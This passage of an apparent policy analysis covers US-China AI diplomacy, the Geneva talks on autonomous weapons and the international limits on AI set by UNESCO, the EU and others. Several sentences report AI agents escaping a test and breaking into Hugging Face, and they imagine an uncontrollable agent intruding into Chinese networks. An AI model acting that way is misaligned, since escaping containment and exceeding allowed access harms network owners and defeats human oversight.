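Chinese investigators would meanwhile see an intrusion from the United States, perhaps with falsified logs, and might reasonably suspect an attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could misread a technical event as an attack without shared criteria for a warning or a common understanding of how to respond.

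Even a prompt message has to reach someone who can use it. The Treasury might call the vice premier's office, while the hospital group, the police and the internet regulator need the information. To help them, the Americans would have to describe how the agent got in, which might reveal a weakness in widely used software or something about the model's abilities. So the Americans might send less than the hospitals need.

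The expert glossaries would cause little trouble here, because both the American and the Chinese definitions of loss of control probably cover an agent that nobody can stop. The officials on duty need a list of triggers, a deadline and a telephone number, and they need the other side to believe them. The 1963 hotline worked without a definition of "emergency", but it connected two leaders who could decide for themselves whether to use it and did not have to wait for a company to tell them about the emergency.

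### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on limits to military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three descriptions of the limit from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
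- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack by 200 drones, which then choose their own targets. A human was involved in launching the operation, so the attack satisfies the third description. It probably violates the first, because the drones make military decisions that no human takes part in. Whether it satisfies the second depends on whether each strike counts as a "major military action" or only the attack as a whole does.

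The agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA. The same leaders did put other promises in writing that day. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported that they joined Vladimir Putin of Russia in a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That wording was old, so it needed little drafting.

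The Chinese account of the meeting is more general. Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on the state news agency Xinhua. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* found no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's report. The article also asked whether a commander may approve a whole operation or must confirm each attack. The two teams of experts on meaningful human control differ on much the same question.

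Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, and the Chinese side may have chosen not to publicise it. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" at a press conference on the same day as Bessent's interview, but the White House did not answer a request for more detail before *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) was published. Until Beijing confirms the military part or the two governments publish a text, it is safer to treat Bessent's account as an American description of a conversation than as evidence of a norm that both states accept.

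### The exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent said the Americans expected to use the next exchange to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary had not listed these subjects.

The Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set the meeting for 27 November and were working out the agenda and participants. Public reporting does not make clear whether the meeting took place or what it produced. The leaders' conversation about AI in Shenzhen could count as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. But five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue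 as due that month.

The United States and China had left definitions to a November meeting. If they met and settled what counts as an incident, that would be a good example of governments agreeing first and defining terms later. If the meeting was delayed, the definitions might be the reason, but the reason could equally be new US chip restrictions, which the Commerce Department announced days before the summit and China opposed.

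Talks between the two militaries have been easier to follow. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In September the presidents also agreed that their governments would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. Officials were still finalising it in November. The Korea Times attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration, which a shared vocabulary with China would not resolve.

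### Why neither government offers to slow down

Trump's main reason is that the United States leads, by his estimate by a year or more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the September summit, and he promised that the United States would not slow down, CBS News reported. According to Frudd, he said in November that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

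Bessent gives a security reason, arguing that attackers are using dangerous Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. But after the Hugging Face incident he said that companies "can slow down anytime they want to". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, objects to international control in principle. He supports dialogue but wrote, in a post that Stan quotes, that it must not "drift toward global governance".

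Chinese officials have mostly explained why they reject American limits, which is not quite the same as rejecting a slowdown by both sides. On 1 December the commerce ministry called the new rules on chips and remote computing an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026). From that point of view, an American proposal to slow down together could look like another way to keep China behind. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any cooperation.

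A government that is ahead in AI wants to keep its lead, and one that is behind does not want to freeze the gap. Neither motive has anything to do with vocabulary. The two governments can still agree on a limit that does not affect the gap, such as human control of nuclear weapons, but a cap on training more powerful models would affect it directly.

### Whether the talks should widen

Most American analysts who have commented want to keep the agenda small. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled partly on the two militaries' talks about encounters at sea. They argue from precedent that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. Kelly, Mishra and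 Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before they need to.

Abiri proposes in Caixin that the talks go further and next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to behaviour red lines, because the two governments would be discussing duties on companies. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is a cautious step in this direction.

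There is also disagreement about who should take part. The logogram proposal would limit the channel to the United States and China because they lead in advanced AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. Yuyuan Tantian calls for giving more countries a voice in the discussion. It also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that the state could begin cooperating with China before the federal government does. A state can compare safety practices with Chinese officials but cannot make commitments about American nuclear weapons.

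The narrower approach seems better for the incident channel, which needs to work quickly and mainly concerns companies from two countries. It is less convincing for red lines, because two governments that only exchange information may understand each other's tests very well after five years without having prohibited anything.

### Definitions and compliance

Neither government has published a shared definition for any of these agreements. The table lists the most important terms they left undefined and what an outsider could check.

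| Agreement | Form | Open terms | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | In both governments' written accounts | "Human control" | Almost nothing without access to command systems |
| Dialogue, 2026 | In both governments' written accounts | Name of the technology, scope of "risks" | Whether announced meetings take place |
| Incident channel, 2026 | In both governments' written accounts | "Incident" | Whether a warning preceded an incident that later became public |
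| Military decisions, 2026 | Spoken, reported by the American side | "Involved", "major" | Very little |

The two governments reached these agreements without shared definitions, perhaps more easily because the agreements required so little of either side. Only the nuclear statement and, if Beijing confirms it, the Shenzhen understanding resemble use red lines, and none of the four is a behaviour red line.

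Compliance is hard to judge even where the wording is fairly clear. The Athens participants' worry about rubber-stamped launch decisions also applies to the 2024 promise. The lack of known violations is therefore weak evidence that both sides have kept it.

The incident channel is a little easier to judge in hindsight. If journalists discover that an American AI agent damaged a Chinese network, they can ask whether and when Washington sent a warning. But if no messages are sent, there may have been no serious incidents, companies may have hidden them, or officials may have decided not to use the channel.

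TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance on military decisions. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reported. Depending on how its officers use the drones, such a command could comply with all three of Bessent's descriptions or routinely violate the first. China's military also wants AI to speed up its decisions, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Liao told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then still be involved in every decision but might rarely change one.

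## The negotiations on autonomous weapons since 2014

Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than twelve years, long enough to develop a shared vocabulary and expertise in negotiating on AI. Their talks are therefore the most thorough test so far of the objection that governments need both before they can agree red lines. In September 2026 the delegates agreed on a description of the weapons and a list of rules for them. When they met again in November, they could not agree to turn the list into a binding treaty.

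### A convention that any member can block

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which dates from 1980 and covers weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its prohibitions are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add another protocol.

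The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new protocol or even a mandate to negotiate one. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying the Guardian, reports that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties did agree a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

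### From principles to draft treaties

In 2013 the parties authorised the first informal meeting of experts, and the experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles do not prohibit anything, and no government had to change a weapons programme to accept them.

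Many delegations came to favour a two-part approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. China's division into unacceptable and acceptable weapons is one version. How strict the approach is depends on which weapons it bans. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to target people directly. The expert group was much more cautious in its 2023 report. It concluded that armies must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law, and that states should limit other autonomous weapons' targets and the duration and scope of their operations (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*).

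The Red Cross would ban any drone that recognises enemy soldiers by their uniforms and kills them without human approval. Under the 2023 conclusions, an army could use such a drone if it distinguished soldiers from civilians, and from soldiers trying to surrender, well enough to satisfy existing law. Delegates who understand both rules can still disagree about which to adopt.

A lack of drafts did not delay the talks either. In 2023 fourteen states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a draft protocol, and the conference papers already included a compilation of definitions (Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). A year later Australia, Canada, Japan and others proposed draft articles based on the existing laws of war (Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*).

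### The description that experts agreed

In November 2023 the parties asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last four words allowed delegates to write rules without deciding whether they would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as governments commented. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, and In den Bosch held many informal consultations.

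The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still meets this description if an operator set the parameters of its targets, or if it can be used only to damage objects. The draft also states that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government could accept the description and withdraw its support later if it disliked the rules.

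Delegates changed the wording again before they adopted their report on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch read out that day the group's understanding that the description depends on what a weapon can do. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function. The blinding-laser protocol uses a test of purpose, which is easy to dispute. Under the new description, a manufacturer could not take a drone out of the category by calling it a reconnaissance aircraft if it could also choose and attack targets.

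In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which seems to work as an exception. It refers to a group that the people planning the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A missile that a commander sends against one group of warships would therefore apparently fall outside the description, even if the missile selects which ship to hit. A munition that searches an area for any enemy radar would fall inside it, because its users have chosen only a class of target. American and Chinese experts' definitions of human control conflict over that kind of anti-ship missile, so the delegates had avoided one of the difficult cases.

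### Control or judgement

Delegates argued for years about what humans must do when they use an autonomous weapon. Supporters of a treaty usually ask for "meaningful human control". The United States prefers "human judgement", the term in the Pentagon's own directive. A commander can exercise judgement before launch by studying the intelligence and deciding to release the weapon, but "control" suggests that somebody can still affect what the weapon does afterwards.

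The rolling text combined the two in "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegations were still debating what this meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The December draft does not define the phrase. It lists things that states should do to achieve it:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
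- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning during it
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself

Suppose an army releases a drone that an operator can switch off, and that may attack only tanks, inside a square ten kilometres wide, for two hours and no more than three times. The army has followed most of the list, although nobody approves the individual strikes. Officers could apply these measures without agreeing on a theory of control, and the list is probably the most useful thing the group did about vocabulary. The measures are worded more weakly than the draft's prohibitions, because states "should" take them, whereas the prohibitions use the phrase "it is prohibited".

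The prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. They forbid the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with the laws of war for some other reason. One prohibition is a little more specific about what this means for a machine, forbidding its use if its "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as those laws require.

By the final session the phrase about control had changed, and the chair and the Turkish delegate both spoke of "control and human judgment". "Human" clearly applied to both nouns in the earlier version, but it may now apply only to "judgment", so a government could argue that an automatic safety system provides the control.

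### The last day of drafting

Reaching Critical Will reported that early in 2026 some participants complained that the draft had dropped earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. A predictable weapon is one whose users can foresee what it will do, and a traceable one leaves enough of a record for investigators to reconstruct why it attacked. Such language was back in the draft by the last session, where one delegate called it crucial for meaningful human control.

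American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays reports from the Washington Post and Human Rights Watch. They removed the requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethics, and one requiring humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The final text also no longer referred to traceability, explainability, or the design and development of the weapons. It still required human control and judgement and restricted weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war.

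At a preparatory meeting a few days later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Both descriptions are fair, because the governments had a common text for the first time, but those that wanted strong rules had made major concessions to get it.

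Turkey's statement on the last day shows how some governments could accept the text. Its delegate said for the record that the elements created no new legal obligations and that "must" referred only to obligations a state already had. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Its delegation understood every important word in the text and was careful to limit what each one committed Turkey to.

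### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties review the whole convention every five years. In 2021 they failed to agree to start negotiations on autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2021) concluded that supporters should look for another route. The next review began on 16 November 2026. Guterres had wanted a legally binding instrument by the end of that year. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch said in March that governments would realistically miss that deadline.

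Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties negotiate a binding instrument to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others, and wanted to finish within a year. Support had grown quickly. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 of the 128 parties as ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. During the conference it counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty, and Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, put the number at around 100.

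In October, 163 states had voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations on rules. That is a larger number, but voting in New York for an instrument of unspecified legal force commits a government to less than accepting a negotiating mandate does. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Agenda on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists the five votes against and some of the nine abstentions.

| Government | Vote in October | Position on a treaty |
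|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | No new restrictions or prohibitions, further discussion under the convention |
| United States | Against | Five-year process towards a non-binding instrument |
| Israel | Against | Opposed to the seven states' approach |
| China | Abstained | Willing to consider a new protocol, according to the Guardian |

China's position is the hardest to determine. In September its delegate asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate", reached by consensus. China gave up nothing by asking for this while Russia and the United States were opposed, and it may never have to show whether it would accept a protocol.

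It is also unclear where the states in the middle stood. Antena 3's account of the Guardian's report says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one, but also lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. A French attempt to combine binding and non-binding provisions, described in HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, may explain part of the contradiction.

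The conference spent much of its week on procedure. Russia objected on the first morning to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and blocked the agenda, so the president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, had to continue in informal meetings. On Thursday the Russian delegation asked for changes to passages of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons. On the last day Egypt's delegates shouted at the president because non-member states had been excluded from the negotiations. The parties had come to formally review the convention but never did.

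Negotiators reached a compromise on Saturday, 21 November, after talking through the night. The expert group will meet again in 2027 and 2028 to develop, by consensus, an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, A News reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), Thöni called the mandate a "concrete result", while Human Rights Watch and other critics dismissed the outcome as another postponement.

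The new mandate is somewhat stronger than the last one because the group is now supposed to work out an instrument, not only its elements. But the same states can block it in 2028.

### How much of this was Washington's doing

Reports of the conference assign blame differently. Khaama Press and The News International list the United States, Russia and Israel together as opponents of binding rules. Diplomats told The Guardian, however, that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while the American delegates had looked for a statement that everyone could accept.

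The September talks produced a similar disagreement. Washington formally approached at least six governments to win support for its changes to the text. One diplomat took this as a sign that the Americans wanted consensus, according to Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). But another told the same reporters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months.

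These accounts are compatible if they refer to different things. Russia seems to have been mainly responsible for the lost days and cancelled meetings. On the substance, the United States had voted against the October resolution, helped to remove safeguards in September and proposed five years of work on a non-binding outcome. Without the Russian delegation, the seven states would very probably still have failed to get their mandate. American delegates told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, in the conversation that led to the Shenzhen understanding, but still declined to support a binding rule.

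### The summit in A Coruña

One state can block any decision in Geneva, but none could at the summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. More than 80 governments sent delegations. The organisers offered them a declaration in favour of human accountability for AI weapons, clear chains of command and, where possible, openness about oversight. It had no legal force, and any government could endorse it whatever the others did.

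Only 35 countries endorsed the international declaration on military AI, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, which relays reporting by Reuters. France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine were among them, but the United States and China were not. Officials said that governments feared falling behind rivals who accepted fewer limits, and that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate.

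The principles were general and used familiar words. The United States had endorsed a comparable document at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, under a different president. The change of government therefore explains its decision not to endorse the principles in 2026 better than difficulty with the vocabulary does. The summit's final report, "Pathways to Action", included more practical advice that governments can follow without signing anything. For example, it recommended that armed forces document how they make decisions when they use automated weapons (heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*).

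### Words, people or interests

There is some evidence that disagreement over wording slowed the talks. Twelve years is a long time to spend agreeing on a description, and diplomats told Reuters on the last day of the September session that they were still debating "lethality". "Predictable" is also a difficult standard, because no weapon is completely predictable in a war. A government could reasonably want to know how much unpredictability the rule would allow before accepting it. However, the two delegations that objected could have proposed a threshold instead of having the term deleted.

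The order of events in 2026 suggests more clearly that definitions were not the main obstacle. In September, the United States and Russia joined the consensus on a text much closer to what they wanted, but in November they still opposed turning it into binding rules. If definitions had been the main obstacle, opposition should have weakened once the delegates had settled them.

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons had big advantages, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. A European diplomat told the Guardian that there was no political will to match the urgency of the problem, RBC-Ukraine reports.

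But the September consensus is weaker evidence about vocabulary than it first seems. Turkey accepted the text because it bound nobody, and other governments may have accepted it for the same reason. The December draft said that its description did not prevent later changes or the exclusion of certain types of weapon. If the group starts to write a binding protocol, some governments will probably reopen the description, because each type of weapon it covers will then be subject to binding rules. Delegates can write definitions before they agree on anything else, but they may have to renegotiate them later.

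A lack of trained people explains little of the deadlock. The United States and Russia each brought about ten legal experts to the September session, nearly double the number from many other countries. They were the best equipped to negotiate but were among the least willing to do so. Smaller delegations may have found it harder to defend their preferred wording through a 15-hour session, so the imbalance could have affected the text. Small countries still had positions of their own. Panama was one of the seven states behind the treaty proposal, and its delegate could explain in detail why the paragraphs on human control were central to the discussion.

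### A treaty made elsewhere

Instead of waiting for 2028, supporters of a ban could pursue a treaty negotiated by a group of states on their own or through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued for this in a 2022 report, according to Common Dreams (2022). States banned cluster munitions outside the convention in 2008, and Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* cites another precedent, the treaty banning nuclear weapons that the General Assembly produced in 2017. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on both treaties, told the Guardian that governments could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in 15 months.

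The supporters could start from the experts' text, restore what the United States and Russia removed, and add the Red Cross's ban on weapons that target people. They could also change "should" to "must". No delegation could hold up their agenda for a week.

The governments with the most advanced weapons would stay out of such a treaty. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. States that do join may leave when they feel threatened, as several European countries left the landmine ban because of Russia. An army that relies on drones to hold its front line is unlikely to give up autonomy while its enemy keeps it, and Russia would be outside the treaty from the start.

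Such a treaty could still have some effect. Weapons makers in member countries would have to stop producing what it banned, and their customers elsewhere would lose a supplier. The treaty might also make the weapons harder to defend politically, though supporters would not know for years whether it had. Members could show that a prohibition is workable, for example by agreeing on tests for predictability that other countries later adopt.

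Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive, and Britain and China have said they want the work to continue under the convention. Supporters could negotiate in both forums, since the expert group will meet until 2028 anyway. That would be harder for a small foreign ministry, which might have to send the same two or three specialists to both sets of talks.

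## What wider groups of governments have signed or enacted

A treaty on autonomous weapons among willing states would follow other limits on AI that governments have set without every major power. UNESCO's members adopted two short prohibitions in 2021, the European Union's ban on eight AI practices took effect in 2025, and the Council of Europe has opened a binding convention on AI for signature. Texts that more governments have accepted generally require less of them.

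### UNESCO's two prohibitions

All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It consists mostly of general principles, but it also states plainly that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg that UNESCO's principles have the widest support among governments of the hundreds of sets that organisations have written.

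The recommendation has no legal force. Members are supposed to apply it through their own laws and report on their progress, but they face no penalty if they don't. It also doesn't define "social scoring" or "mass surveillance". China accepted the sentence despite its vast network of street cameras, and so did Britain, whose intelligence agencies can lawfully collect communications data in bulk. Without a definition, each can maintain that its own programme isn't mass surveillance.

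This makes compliance almost impossible to judge. UNESCO has helped dozens of governments assess how ready they are to apply the recommendation, which is a sign of interest but not evidence that any of them ended a surveillance programme because of it.

The United States was not a member in 2021. It rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

### A binding convention without a ban of its own

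The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention legally binds states that ratify it, but it sets no red lines. Its closest provision requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

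Suppose two parties assess the same facial recognition system. One bans it and the other decides that existing safeguards are enough. Both have complied.

The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to other companies or take "other appropriate measures". During the drafting, the United States and some other non-European states reportedly wanted to leave private companies out, and this choice was the compromise. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect their national security.

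The signatories of the Council of Europe's convention on AI include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and the United States, which signed under President Biden. But the convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened for signature, too few had ratified it, so there was no compliance to examine.

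### The eight practices that the EU forbids

The EU's AI Act contains actual prohibitions, with fines for breaking them. In simplified form, it forbids:

- manipulating people, through hidden or deceptive techniques, into harmful decisions
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to the same end
- social scoring
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
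- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the fines since August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. The Act covers American and Chinese companies that sell their systems in the EU, but it does not cover military or national security uses.

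The EU adopted these prohibitions before it had finished explaining them. The European Commission published its guidelines on the eight practices, which run to well over 100 pages, two days after the prohibitions took effect. The EU could act in this order because the Act already contained fairly detailed definitions and courts can settle what remains unclear. Governments that sign a declaration usually have no such definitions and no court to interpret the text.

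A shortage of institutions also caused some trouble. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Even with good enforcement, the number of fines would be a poor measure of compliance, because it wouldn't include companies that quietly drop a forbidden product.

All eight are red lines on use. The Act doesn't ban self-replication, and it handles loss of control by requiring the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October 2026 that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. A few days later, around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI with strong hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious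 incidents. They also wanted developers to keep such models off external networks at first.

The scientists have the better argument when it comes to accidents during testing. The Act mostly does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from a test. European regulators could fine a company for many things after a release, but they have little control over earlier testing in a Californian laboratory.

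### Social scoring in UNESCO, EU and Chinese rules

UNESCO, the EU and China all have rules relevant to social scoring, so it is a good test of whether rules with the same wording forbid the same conduct.

UNESCO uses the term "social scoring" without defining it. The EU's ban covers AI systems that score people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to people being treated badly either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.

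China's social credit system is a collection of records and blacklists, and some cities have added points schemes. There is no single national score for individuals, though many people abroad believe there is. The best-known blacklist contains people who could obey a court judgment, usually an order to pay a debt, but don't. They cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets. Guidance issued by the State Council in December 2020 requires such penalties to have a legal basis and to fit the offence.

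| Case | UNESCO | EU AI Act | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's AI refuses a loan because the applicant missed earlier repayments | Probably not social scoring | Outside the ban, though strict rules on credit scoring apply | Allowed |
| A city's AI deducts points for traffic fines, and low scorers wait longer for public housing | Probably prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed only if the penalty has a legal basis |
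| People on a court's list of defaulters cannot buy air tickets | Unclear | Outside the Act if clerks compile the list, doubtful if an AI system does | Allowed |

Chinese and European officials both require penalties to be proportionate, but they differ over penalising people in one part of life for what they did in another. The EU treats this as a reason to forbid a score, while Chinese policy deliberately uses it to make people keep their obligations.

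A better translation would not remove this difference, and a precise definition would make it harder to ignore. China and the EU's member states could all accept UNESCO's sentence partly because it does not settle the point. Under a binding global ban on social scoring, they would have to decide whether a state may bar debtors from flying. Even then, the ban might not cover a list of barred debtors if no AI was involved.

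### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control at the UN on 21 September 2026. Unlike most signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the leaders who signed it are in office. The text, which appears on the Finnish president's website as President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

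- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that can "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

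The leaders also declare that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. The Call does not prohibit any particular use or behaviour, so it sets no red line in the strict sense, but it does ask for some of what governments would need to enforce one.

The most important undefined term is "capability thresholds". A threshold could be a score on a test of hacking ability, evidence that a model can copy itself, or the amount of computing power used in training. If a new American model completed 60% of a standard hacking test, the institution would call governments together under a 50% threshold but not under a 70% one. Someone also has to run the test, and a country without access to the model would have to trust the company's result. Hindustan Times pointed out that the Call creates no agency and leaves these details for governments to negotiate.

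Early reports disagreed about who had signed. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission, probably because it counted Finland twice. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* listed the right countries but called Singapore the only Asian one, although Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates were also on the list.

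The other signatories at the launch were Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, South Africa, Spain and Turkey. Only eight of the EU's 27 national governments signed, and von der Leyen's signature does not commit the other 19. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The Call remained open to other leaders.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He told the news agency AWP that the EU and the United States could already act by enforcing European legislation and the laws against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thought the threat of prison or fines in the billions would soon change executives' behaviour. Enforcement would be quicker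 than a treaty, but laws against hacking usually require intent, and a company whose AI agent escaped by accident could argue that nobody intended the break-in.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members are supposed to give governments relevant evidence without prescribing policy. Neither body's mandate covers military AI.

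The day the Call launched, the panel released a brief on AI safety and the risks of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The Straits Times reported that the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" and needed to adapt. Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel.

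The panel could help governments agree on a shared vocabulary, since those that distrust each other's scientists may accept measurements from a group they appointed together. For example, it could recommend tests for the thresholds that the Call leaves undefined. But when the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, the United States and Paraguay voted against.

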